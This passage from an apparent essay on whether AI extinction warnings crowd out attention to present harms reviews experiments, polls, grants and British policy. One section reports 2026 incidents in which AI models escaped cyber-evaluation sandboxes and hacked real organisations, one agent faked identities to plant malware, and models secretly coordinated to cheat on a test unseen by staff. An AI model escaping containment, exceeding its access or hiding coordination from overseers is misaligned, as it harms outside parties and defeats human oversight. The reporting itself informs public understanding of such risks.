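A motive does affect how strong the claim is as evidence. If an executive would warn of extinction whether or not the risk was real, we learn nothing about the risk from the warning, and a reporter should look for people with less to gain. Such people are not hard to find, since most signatories of the extinction statement were academics who did not work for industry, according to Brauner and Chan, who helped write the statement and collect its signatures.

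Companies can also gain from dismissing the risk. A California bill that the Center for AI Safety helped draft would have required large AI companies to test their systems for safety and exposed them to legal liability. A company that wanted to avoid such rules had a reason to call the danger imaginary. Price warns more generally that people with interests at stake may attack those who raise an alarm. Price would ignore such attacks unless they bear on whether the warning is credible.

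Loi and colleagues explain why executives might still prefer to talk about extinction. The risk costs a company nothing in the near future, because profits continue if AI stays under control and no longer matter if it doesn't. A discriminatory hiring program, by contrast, could bring a lawsuit this year. A reporter interviewing a chief executive about extinction would therefore do well to ask about present harms such as discriminatory hiring too.

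### Whose injuries go unreported

Some people harmed by AI do not know it. Brauner and Chan describe an American algorithm that was supposed to direct health care to the patients who needed it most. It estimated need from past spending, and because the health system had spent less on Black patients, it discriminated against them. A patient who missed out on care would have had little chance of noticing the discrimination, and so would a reporter who spoke only to the program's seller.

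The Dutch tax authority used risk profiles created with AI to accuse families of fraud and demand large repayments. The false accusations pushed tens of thousands of families into poverty. The victims knew that something was wrong but had little power to stop it.

When executives and famous scientists choose the subject, injuries like these can go unreported, because the people who suffer them do not publish open letters. Loi and colleagues add that extinction looks like a neutral subject, since almost everyone opposes it. Politicians can discuss it without deciding who should bear the harms AI causes now.

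But dropping stories about extinction would not by itself bring the Dutch families into the news. Newsroom routines favour product launches, so an editor with fewer extinction stories might run more stories about launches. Poor families would also die in an extinction, and they have no more say over what AI companies build than they had over the tax authority's risk profiles. The argument about voice is mainly about whom to interview. It is a strong argument, and it applies to stories about extinction as much as to stories about welfare.

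### Covering both

Several researchers have argued that nobody should have to choose between present and long-term concerns. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, proposed that "presentists" and "futurists" reconcile around their shared interest in AI. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, argued that people worried about the distant future should pay attention to present research and policies, because these could shape what happens much later, and that people worried about the present could use the other side's forecasting and planning.

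Brauner and Chan go further and argue that present harms and extinction risk share causes. One is that engineers do not know how to build AI that reliably behaves as they intend, as the health algorithm showed. Another is competition, which pushes companies to release systems too early. Microsoft rushed out its Bing chatbot, which threatened and insulted users.

They propose measures that would address both kinds of risk, including public oversight of the computing power and data that AI needs, human control over critical decisions, and more spending on safety and on AI's social effects. They also want independent audits, which have already exposed bias in facial recognition and might one day catch a system that is escaping human control. Newspapers can similarly investigate how companies test their products, since weak testing matters both to people who fear discrimination and to people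 who fear a takeover.

Sætra and Danaher propose using the risk matrix, a tool companies use to sort dangers by likelihood and impact. They tentatively place extinction at low likelihood and very high impact, and bias at very high likelihood and lower impact. They compare managing both to running a chemical company, which has to prevent spills now while preparing for changes that threaten its whole business. In *Bridging the gap*, Stix and Maas suggest an "incompletely theorized agreement", a legal concept in which people support the same measure for different reasons.

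Some critics do not want such an agreement. Sætra and Danaher quote Bender's view that people who warn of extinction are "not natural allies" of those working on present harms. They doubt that a matrix would change such critics' minds. Loi and colleagues think that cooperation breaks down when one side's calculations always put extinction first. The common causes also have limits. A teenager who makes a pornographic deepfake of a classmate is using software that does what its user wants, so making AI more obedient would not help the victim.

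### How smaller harms could add up

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh connects present harms to existential risk more directly in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. In a "decisive" catastrophe, a superintelligent machine suddenly destroys humanity or permanently cripples it. In an "accumulative" one, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until another shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. Climate change is similar, because each greenhouse gas emission does little damage but the combined damage may be irreversible.

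Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040, in which no single AI system intends the harm that occurs. Deepfakes have made public debate almost impossible, automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and constant surveillance has made people afraid to speak freely. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, and riots break out among people who no longer trust the news or their governments. Countries are too busy with their own crises to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

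One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more closely connected, citing COVID-19 as a local crisis that soon disrupted economies everywhere. But the world economy recovered from the pandemic, so the example is better evidence that shocks spread than that recovery could become impossible.

Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh answers that this complexity is realistic. She calls for a network of organizations that monitor different parts of society and share warnings, along with central oversight of the most advanced AI. Newspapers could help by reporting how one harm makes another worse, as when deepfakes weaken trust in the officials who would manage an emergency.

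The accumulative hypothesis gives even an editor concerned mainly with extinction another reason to cover present harms. It does not resolve the complaint about evidence, because the 2040 scenario is as much a forecast as Christiano's. It also does not justify ignoring a sudden takeover, which could happen even in a society that had dealt with bias and deepfakes.

### From forecast to event

One long-predicted danger was documented in the summer of 2026. In July, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, reported that someone had broken into its systems. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* reported the following week that OpenAI had identified its own models as the intruders. OpenAI had been testing their hacking abilities when they broke out of an isolated environment. Hugging Face's chief executive called the incident "possibly the first of its kind", according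 to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). A reporter for Fortune (2026) likened Hugging Face's 23-page account to a science-fiction novel.

The disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs. It found that its models had entered the real systems of three organisations, as it reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). According to ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026), the models' instructions described the exercise as a simulation without internet access. The models did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company running the tests. Older models kept hacking after they found evidence that they had reached the open internet, while the newest one stopped.

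Further cases followed in August. Britain's AI safety laboratory and OpenAI disclosed more escapes on the same day, including one by an agent that faked identities to plant malware (Constantin, 2026, *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal*). The Washington Post's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026) reported that a group of OpenAI's models had set up a secret message board to exchange ideas for cheating on a test, and that staff did not notice for weeks.

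Before July, an editor could have dismissed a story about AI agents attacking strangers' computers as speculation. After that, it was a present harm, with a company harmed and a written account of the break-in. It was also evidence about long-term risk, because systems that can escape their tests will be harder to control. Company interest explains only part of this story. AI developers may like the public to know how capable their models are, but Hugging Face had reported the break-in before OpenAI took responsibility, and a government laboratory found similar behaviour.

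Extinction from AI is still a forecast. Anthropic said it had seen no evidence of a model "pursuing a goal of its own", and its models broke in with basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords. The models were running on computers that people maintained, so the break-ins did not mean that AI could survive without humans. Anthropic did not name the three organisations, as PBS noted, so journalists could not check everything and had to rely largely on the company's description of what its models had done there.

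## Experiments and polls on whether extinction warnings crowd out present harms

Heaven, Pineau, and Richards and colleagues argued that concern about extinction draws attention away from other harms from AI, but none of them had measured this effect. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the idea on 10,800 people in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Their experiments are the most direct evidence on how extinction headlines affect readers' other worries about AI.

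### Five headlines and a questionnaire

Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments in 2024. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part more than once. They found participants through Prolific, a site that pays people to answer surveys, and balanced each sample for ideology and gender. They preregistered the experiments, putting their hypotheses on record before collecting any data.

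In each experiment, one group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to human existence, a second read five about its immediate risks, and a third read five about its benefits. A control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news stories in the style of the *New York Times* so that the tone would be the same across subjects.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. Study 1 measured "capability", meaning how likely participants thought AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, each outcome. Hoes and Gilardi came to think this question was ambiguous, because a high rating could mean that an outcome seemed probable or that it seemed serious. So in Study 2 they asked separately about likelihood (how probable the outcome was within the next ten years) and impact (how significant it would be if it happened). Study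 3 used all three measures.

The extinction headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential risk. On a five-point scale, they raised AI's perceived capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points in Study 1 and 0.25 in Study 3. These shifts are small, about 7 and 6 percent of the scale's range.

If the distraction hypothesis is right, ratings of present harms should fall after people read about extinction. The table compares people who read the extinction headlines with people who read none. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually look for one below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, and three or four would have p-values below 0.05 by luck even if no headline had any effect. They therefore also calculated stricter, adjusted p-values, which appear in brackets. A dash means the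 article gives no result.

| Rating of present harms | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, 1 to 5 | +0.18 (below 0.01) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Capability, 1 to 10 | – | – | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood, 1 to 10 | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact, 1 to 10 | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

Six of the seven differences are increases, but only the one in Study 1 is clear after adjustment. The extinction headlines seem to have left concern about present harms roughly unchanged or raised it slightly.

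The exception is the fall of 0.42 in Study 2. Its adjusted p-value misses the usual threshold too narrowly to justify ignoring the result. The fall is also psychologically plausible, since a biased hiring program may seem minor to someone who has just read about human extinction. Study 3 gives a better reason for doubt. It had more participants, and its unadjusted p-value of 0.45 implies that the true effect probably lies between a fall of about 0.2 and a rise of about 0.4, a range that does not include a fall as large as the one in Study 2.

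But Study 3 differed from Study 2 in its participants and method. Half of the people in Study 2 were British, and each participant rated one randomly chosen statement about each kind of outcome. Everyone in Study 3 was American and rated all the statements. British readers might react differently, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment in Britain.

People rated present harms as more likely than existential ones even after reading about extinction. They gave the two kinds of risk similar scores for impact, which is strange because extinction would kill everyone. Perhaps many participants gave every risk a high score, which left no room on the ten-point scale to rate extinction higher. Whatever the reason, they do not seem to have reasoned as Pineau feared, by treating extinction as infinitely bad and ranking it above every other danger.

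### What the design leaves out

Each participant saw five headlines in a single survey. Someone who has read such headlines every week for three years might have begun to ignore them, or to overlook other AI risks. The control group had also lived through the publicity of 2023, so any distraction from earlier warnings would have affected both groups. The experiments therefore measure the effect of five more headlines.

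Rating risks also does not require participants to choose between them, because a person can give both deepfakes and extinction nine out of ten. An editor cannot lead one front page with both, and a legislative committee can hold only a limited number of hearings. Hoes and Gilardi did not study editors or officials, so their result is not evidence against critics who worried mainly about space in the news or time in government.

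The article also tests only whether extinction warnings distract people from present harms. Richards and colleagues claim that the reverse does not happen. To check this, researchers would need to test whether headlines about bias and deepfakes make people less concerned about extinction.

In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes said that talking about distant dangers does not "automatically" make people less alert to current ones. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who had argued alongside Lazar and Howard in 2023 that other AI risks were much more urgent than extinction, went further when the article came out, saying that he had been wrong about distraction and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He treated the distraction of individuals and the distraction of groups that lobby governments as separate fears, and thought that neither had come true.

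### Longer messages

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the views of an audience that heard much more argument than five headlines contain. At Harvard on 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes, drawing on his book with Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised common objections. The audience asked questions at the end.

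About 180 people attended, and 89 answered the same questions before and after. Their average estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction or leave humanity permanently powerless rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, 6 lowered them and 54 left them unchanged. Views changed most among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine of whom became more worried and none less worried. Two of the ten self-described experts became less worried, and the other eight did not become more worried.

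These people were not typical, because even before the talk they put the risk at about ten times the 5 percent that the median AI researcher gave to a similar question in 2023, although Kestin and Soares asked them to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. There was no comparison group, and some people may have felt they should agree with the speaker. Kestin and Soares also did not ask about present harms, so we can't tell whether the newcomers worried less about anything else.

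Wilson had similar success with much less effort. In a pilot study, after people read a three-minute article about superintelligence, 52 percent said they were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, and 56 percent said they were more supportive of federal regulation. This is weak evidence, because people are poor judges of how much their own views have changed and can often guess which answer a researcher hopes for.

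Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes a different approach, in which present harms prepare the audience for warnings of catastrophe. In a dial test, focus group members turn a dial to show how they feel about each part of a message as they hear it. Engagious held two rounds in July and August 2026, with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. The message began with current problems such as lost jobs, harm to children and loss of privacy, then moved to catastrophe and finally to proposals for regulation.

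In July the message cited warnings from Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic to support its claims about catastrophe. Liberals found these warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Engagious then replaced them with the story of the Hugging Face break-in, whose details had become public between the rounds. It reports a "sizable persuasive effect" in August, when people who heard the story no longer thought the future dangers implausible.

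We can't credit the break-in with all of that change, because Engagious also altered other parts of the message between rounds. The new version dropped a claim that AI makes people dumber and admitted that the risks sounded like science fiction. Engagious did not assign people to the two versions at random, and it gives no scores. Still, it expected that concern about jobs and children would make people more willing to listen to warnings of catastrophe, and the August groups reacted as if it did. If worry about present harms crowded out worry about catastrophe, opening with those harms should have made the groups less willing to listen.

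AI news can only distract people who have seen it, and most of the participants had never heard of the Hugging Face break-in before their session, even though major news outlets had covered it.

### Do extinction warnings move people to act?

A different criticism of extinction warnings is that they accomplish very little. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that years of prominent warnings have not produced sustained public mobilisation. Most of the team work for the Seismic Foundation and the Centre for Future Generations. They take extinction risk seriously and want regulation to reduce it, but they recommend campaigning on jobs, children and relationships to win that regulation.

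Their best evidence is a message test. On 20 and 21 October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 Americans about 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the messages and asked which was most likely, and which least likely, to make the person take an action such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. This method, called maximum difference scaling, forces people to choose, unlike the ratings in the Zurich experiments.

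Of the six themes, messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children and then weapons of mass destruction. Messages about existential risk did worst overall. They ranked last or second-to-last in most demographic groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

Chance is unlikely to explain the ranking, because each message appeared roughly 3,500 times. But a theme that comes last in a forced choice may still persuade people, and nobody in the test actually signed a petition. Each theme also had only three messages, a small sample of what could be written about it. A single message about a chatbot that was "a good therapist" until it made the user doubt what was real lowered the mental health average. Without it, that theme would have scored about zero, meaning that people picked its messages as best and worst almost equally often.

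Trippenbach and colleagues also used Google Trends, which tracks how often people search for a phrase. Searches for "AI extinction" rose from a very low base to a peak in late May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its statement. The British summit that November made little difference. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported that the parents of Adam Raine blamed a chatbot for their 16-year-old son's suicide. People can support regulation without searching for it, and Trippenbach and colleagues accept that the search data are volatile and limited.

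Their explanation for the failure is more speculative. They suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and take little interest in dangers unconnected to their own lives. Psychologists have studied all of these tendencies, but Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that the tendencies affect how people respond to messages about AI. The idea that people shut out frightening messages also fits poorly with Tannenbaum's review, which found that fear appeals usually work, especially when they include something people can do.

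A poll from the following year supports the narrower point that believing in the danger does not make it a political priority. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports on a survey of 3,008 registered American voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Twenty-seven percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues.

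Only about 2 percent of voters both expected AI to cause human extinction and ranked AI as a top issue, while 25 percent expected extinction but did not rank AI as a top issue. Roughly 7 percent of those who expected extinction ranked AI as a top issue, compared with about 5 percent of everyone else. Given the rounding in these figures, expecting extinction seems to have made almost no difference to whether a voter ranked AI as a top issue. Most of the voters who did so must have had other reasons.

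These results are awkward for both sides of the dispute, because warnings with so little effect on people's priorities are unlikely to have displaced concern about bias or job losses, or to have much helped the people who issued them.

### Polls that repeat a question

Experiments measure short-term reactions, so they need checking against polls that repeat the same question over years. Our World in Data notes that such data are rare for AI. The longest series on extinction comes from the polling company YouGov, which has asked Americans how concerned they are that AI will "cause the end of the human race on Earth".

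YouGov (2023) first asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI could cause human extinction on 3 April 2023, less than two weeks after the letter calling for a pause. Nineteen percent were very concerned and 27 percent somewhat concerned, but at least four other possible causes of extinction worried more people. By 20 November, after the extinction statement and the British summit, the combined share had fallen from 46 to 43 percent. MarketingProfs reports that it was 36 percent at the end of 2024.

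The first reading may be a little high, because the question followed two others in a short poll and earlier questions often affect people's answers. A ten-point fall is still hard to dismiss, and it happened while extinction warnings were more prominent than at any time before 2023. Either the warnings had little lasting effect or something else, such as everyday use of chatbots, was reassuring people.

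No pollster has tracked a full list of present harms over the same period. The closest substitutes are questions about AI's effects on daily life and work. Pew Research Center (2026) asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned or more excited. Gallup (2026), with Bentley University, asks whether AI does more harm than good, and Quinnipiac University (2026) asks whether it will reduce job opportunities.

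| Share of American adults who... | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| are concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov) | – | 46%, then 43% | 36% | – | – |
| are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Pew Research Center) | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| think AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | – | 40% | – | 31% | 39% |
| expect AI to reduce job opportunities (Quinnipiac University) | – | – | – | 56% | 70% |

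The distraction hypothesis predicts that worry about AI in daily life will fall when fear of extinction rises and recover when that fear fades. But concern about AI in daily life rose 14 points between December 2022 and August 2023, the same months in which extinction first became a major news story. ChatGPT arrived then too, so the warnings may not have caused the increase, but they clearly did not prevent it.

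As fear of extinction faded, worry about daily life did not grow. Pew's figure for such worry barely changed, and Gallup's fell from 40 percent in 2023 to 31 percent in 2025. Several kinds of worry then increased together. Later in 2025, YouGov found that more people feared extinction than in March, and that slightly more were very concerned about particular effects of AI. The exception was that fewer people expected AI to cut jobs in their own industry.

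Pew Research Center found that concern about AI among people over 30 rose mostly between 2021 and 2023, while it has kept rising among adults under 30.

In early 2026, Americans were still far more likely to be concerned about present harms than about extinction. When YouGov asked about technology in general, 84 percent were concerned about its effects on misinformation and 83 percent about its effects on privacy, compared with 41 percent who were concerned that a technology would end the human race. Research on fear and distance had predicted that readers would continue to rank present harms higher, and that prediction has held up well.

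Concern about AI ending humanity has risen among liberals but not conservatives, a split that national averages don't show. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned in 2023, compared with 61 and 44 percent in September 2026. Allaham and colleagues found that right-leaning outlets gave existential risk a larger share of their stories about harms than left-leaning outlets did, so if coverage alone drove concern, it should have risen at least as fast among conservatives. Opinions about AI companies, or about a government friendly to them, may matter more than how often people read about extinction.

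### The polls of September 2026

In mid-September 2026, a new series of warnings about AI received heavy coverage, and pollsters soon asked about them. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds of respondents saw at least a moderate risk. A Politico poll described in Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) also found that most Americans thought AI could destroy humanity. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people and wanted development slowed but not stopped.

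At the end of the month, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 percent of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that future AI "could potentially" threaten human survival. A person who puts the risk at 2 percent could reasonably give that answer. The 27 percent in Jain's poll is the share of voters who thought extinction was likely, so the difference between the two figures doesn't show that fear has grown since June.

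A question that Quinnipiac had also asked in March allows a more useful comparison. In September, 53 percent thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, little changed from March. After a month of alarm about human survival, people were not noticeably more or less worried about how AI would affect their own lives.

When Quinnipiac asked respondents to choose, 52 percent were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent about AI agents doing so on their own. This suggests that warnings about rogue AI had not made the public forget about people who might misuse it. The two answers do not correspond exactly to present and long-term risk, since people could use AI to run a scam or to cause a pandemic.

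Worry was also growing in Britain, according to YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*. In the United States, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* found both optimism and worry. The alarm that followed the warnings of 2023 did not last, and it is too early to tell from these polls whether this alarm did, because none of them is later than September.

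Polls cannot isolate the effect of coverage, because people were also using AI, losing work to it and hearing about it from friends in these years. But together with the experiments, they suggest that the distraction hypothesis is wrong about individual readers. The pandemic studies found that worry about one danger need not reduce worry about another, and the same seems true of AI. The only clear evidence for the hypothesis is the fall in Study 2, which a larger study did not replicate.

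### Searches, followers and grants

People can worry about several harms at once, but their time and money are limited. In late 2023, an AI governance analyst who was more sympathetic to those worried about catastrophe examined whether that spring's extinction warnings had drawn attention or funding away from other causes.

The analyst compared Google searches before and after the warnings. Searches increased for "algorithmic bias", "AI ethics" and most of the best-known critics and organisations concerned with present harms, but fell for lethal autonomous weapons. On Twitter, Bender, Narayanan and Meredith Whittaker all gained followers unusually fast around the time of the warnings, perhaps because reporters covering the warnings wanted opposing views.

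A statistical model gave more mixed results. When interest in existential risk was high, interest in the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, tended to be somewhat higher than general interest in AI would predict. Interest in copyright tended to be lower, though most searches about copyright have nothing to do with AI. The analyst treated copyright as the only topic that might have lost attention, but the model also estimated a small negative effect for "AI ethics", with an uncertainty range that excludes zero.

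These estimates deserve little weight. The model assumes that only general interest in AI affects both kinds of search. A new chatbot that frightens some people and offends others would break that assumption, and several such chatbots came out in 2023. The analyst admitted that the model was inaccurate and that each piece of evidence was weak on its own.

The grant records are easier to interpret. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, three months after the extinction statement, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year. Gebru's institute received $1 million over three years, then $1.1 million over two. On 1 November 2023, ten American foundations announced they would spend more than $200 million on work mainly concerned with present harms, but gave no timeline.

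Foundations can take many months to approve a grant, so some of this money may have been planned before the warnings. But the 2026 grants to the Pulitzer Center, AI Now and Gebru's institute came long afterwards. One reason the Ford Foundation gave for training journalists was to move policymakers away from "hypothetical scenarios". So for at least one large funder, talk of extinction seems to have been a reason to spend more on present harms.

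Open Philanthropy's spending on catastrophic risk was much larger than any of these grants. That spending would be evidence of distraction if the money would otherwise have funded work on bias or surveillance. This seems unlikely, since the foundation's interest in catastrophe is part of a wider philosophy, but nobody can observe what a donor would have done without the warnings. Small organisations without a famous founder may also have found it harder to raise money, which a list of grants to the best-known groups would not show. The available grant records are evidence against the hypothesis that the warnings distracted funders, though weaker than the evidence about readers.

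### Newsrooms are harder to judge

Extinction warnings and present harms compete most obviously in newsrooms, where space and reporters' time are limited. When *TIME* gave its cover to the end of humanity, it could not give the same cover to deepfakes, and a reporter writing up an open letter cannot spend that time requesting records about a welfare program.

Over months, however, the amount of AI news is not fixed. It grew so fast after ChatGPT's release that an extinction story may have replaced a story about a football transfer or a product launch rather than one about AI's present harms. No one has published a monthly count of stories about both kinds of risk through the summer of 2023, so the distraction hypothesis is neither confirmed nor refuted for newsrooms.

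Search data offer one hint that interest in one subject can increase interest in the other. Trippenbach and colleagues found a small peak in searches for "AI extinction" in August 2025 and connected it to the much larger surge of interest in suicides linked to chatbots. News about a present harm had apparently led some people to look up extinction.

Researchers could test editors more directly by showing a few hundred of them a list of the day's stories, with an extinction warning included for half of the editors, and asking each to fill a front page. If the warning usually replaced an investigation into a biased program, the result would support critics such as Crawford in a way that no survey of readers could refute.

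## Did the coverage move lawmakers?

Extinction warnings do not seem to make readers care less about present harms, but lawmakers have less attention to spare than readers do. Heaven claimed in 2023 that emphasising existential risk redirected regulators' attention, but named no regulator as an example. Speeches, summits and laws since then can be checked for one.

### What would count as evidence

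Timing is the easiest thing to check, but it is more useful for ruling out influence than for proving it. Coverage can't have caused a policy that came before it. Even a policy announced a few days after a burst of coverage was probably already under way, because governments need weeks or months to prepare most announcements.

Officials sometimes say that the news prompted them to act. This is stronger evidence, although a politician who already wants a law will readily cite news coverage to support it. If a minister repeats a phrase that only reporters have used, or a reporter's mistake, it probably came from the press. Repeating the one-sentence extinction statement is much weaker evidence, because anyone could read it on the Center for AI Safety's website.

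Lawmakers may also have been responding to other influences. Companies lobby, scientists brief ministers in private, and AI systems do alarming things that officials would hear about without the press. The people who make the news often do the lobbying and briefing too, so it is hard to tell which of their activities worked.

Even proof that coverage of one kind of risk influenced lawmakers would not confirm the distraction hypothesis. We would also need to know whether measures on the other kind stalled or went ahead at the same time, which we sometimes cannot tell from the record.

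### Why a speech is likelier than a law

*The Contingency of the Mass Media's Political Agenda Setting Power* (Walgrave and Van Aelst, 2006) compared 19 studies of whether the news changes what politicians pay attention to. Almost half found a strong effect, while four found hardly any. Much of the disagreement comes from what each team counted as politics. The studies that found strong effects had measured symbolic activity, such as the subjects an American president mentions in public. Studies of laws and spending found much weaker effects, and one found no link between coverage and later budgets.

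Politicians respond to the news partly because they take it as a guide to what voters care about, whether or not it is one. A quick statement shows concern and takes little effort, while a law needs votes, money and staff, and reporters may have lost interest before it passes. Walgrave and Van Aelst therefore expect politicians to ignore most coverage and otherwise to respond either quickly with symbolic gestures or slowly with substantial action. They think responses are rarely both fast and substantial.

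By their account, news influences politicians most when the subject is new, the story is negative, and politicians cannot observe the problem for themselves. AI takeover meets all three conditions. But influence also depends on coverage that points to a solution and on an official who is clearly responsible, and stories about extinction usually have neither. Those stories should therefore lead to hearings and summits more readily than to laws. Stories about a faulty program in a particular agency may lead to fewer speeches but more changes to the rules.

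Walgrave and Van Aelst called their theory preliminary, and most of the studies they compared were American. *Media, political agendas and public policy* (Van Aelst, 2014) adds that the media can frame or amplify issues as well as put them on the agenda. Newspaper coverage might therefore speed up a bill that it did not prompt.

An early example from the US Senate shows that holding a hearing on AI is easier than passing a law. At a hearing in September 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal hoped to pass licensing rules for AI companies by the end of the year, according to *Sen. Blumenthal hopes to pass AI legislation by year’s end*, but they had not passed by then.

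### Britain turns to safety

Britain's government changed its tone on AI in 2023 more visibly than any other. Most of the dates below come from the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (2024).

| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 March | An open letter calls for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems |
| 29 March | The government announces a taskforce to build British AI capabilities |
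| 24 April | The government gives the taskforce £100 million |
| 24 May | Prime Minister Rishi Sunak meets the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
| 30 May | The Center for AI Safety publishes the extinction statement |
| 7 June | Sunak announces a global summit on AI safety |
| 18 June | The government chooses Ian Hogarth to lead the taskforce |
| 7 July | The government announces that it has closed its AI Council, an expert advisory body |
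| 7 September | The taskforce becomes the Frontier AI Taskforce, with an explicit focus on risk |
| 26 October | Sunak quotes the extinction statement in a speech |
| 1–2 November | The summit meets at Bletchley Park, and the taskforce becomes the AI Safety Institute |

Sunak announced the summit eight days after the extinction statement, when policymakers were "in a state of panic", according to ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023). But Punching Up (2023), a news site at the University of Sheffield, reported that he had already discussed safety with the three company heads. All three then signed the statement. Perrigo's *Ground zero for AI safety* (2025) begins its account of Britain's safety policy with that meeting. Because the executives spoke to both Sunak and the public within a week, nobody can separate the effect of the headlines from that of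 the meeting.

It is also hard to tell whether press coverage led to Hogarth's appointment. The *Financial Times* published his popular essay on "God-like AI" in April, and by June he was running the taskforce. The essay may have helped him get the job, but he was also a technology investor who knew the companies.

In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) repeated the extinction statement word for word. He then told people not to lose sleep over the risk and said Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate". This is close to the symbolic response that Walgrave and Van Aelst predict.

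The AI Safety Institute had a budget of about £400 million to the end of the decade and a mandate to test new models. This was an unusually fast and substantial response, but Sunak could set up the institute without passing a law, and he already had some of the money. The £100 million he presented as AI safety funding had gone to the taskforce in April, when its purpose was to speed up British AI and encourage the use of safe models. The warnings of 2023 did not prompt the government to provide that first £100 million, though they may have changed how it used the money.

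British policy continued to address present harms. On the day of Sunak's speech, the Online Safety Act became law. It made sharing intimate deepfakes without consent a crime and gave internet companies new duties to remove child abuse material. Ministers had published a draft in 2021, so the AI news of 2023 had little influence on the Act, but the talk of extinction did not stop it either. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley declaration, a non-binding statement that mentioned bias and privacy as well as catastrophic harm.

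Critics could still point to how the government divided its money and attention. Its Fairness Innovation Challenge had £400,000, far less than the safety institute's budget. In September the government disbanded the advisory board of its Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. The minister responsible said he wanted more agility and had not lost interest in responsible innovation. According to Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit*, experts thought the government was still too focused on speculative catastrophes.

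But the government had decided how to handle bias before the extinction statement. Its white paper of March 2023 left the problem to existing regulators, who would apply principles without legal force, so the later warnings did not displace a planned law against biased AI. Legislation on deepfakes and abuse material went ahead alongside the warnings. It is impossible to tell whether ministers would otherwise have devoted more advice and money to other present harms.

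### The Lords object

The House of Lords committee opened its inquiry in July 2023, heard 41 expert witnesses, and published its report the following February. Its members concluded that the government had "pivoted too far towards a narrow focus on high-stakes AI safety". They called concerns about existential risk exaggerated and warned that these must not distract policymakers from more immediate priorities. ITPro's *The UK government’s AI goals are being stifled by ‘apocalyptic concerns’* used a more vivid adjective than the report's summary, which refers to "existential risk".

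The committee's position seems to support the distraction hypothesis only in part. It wanted faster action on cyberattacks, child abuse material, disinformation and discrimination, but it complained at least as much about lost business opportunities. It wanted more computing power, more support for university spinouts and wider use of AI by companies. The computer scientist Wendy Hall told members that plans for skills, adoption by industry and help for disrupted sectors were "slipping". Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, disagreed and said that the government's work remained balanced even though the public rhetoric had changed.

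Members did not blame newspapers for the shift. They worried more about companies' influence on the rules, and the Open Data Institute told them that big technology firms had largely shaped the summit's narrow view of risk.

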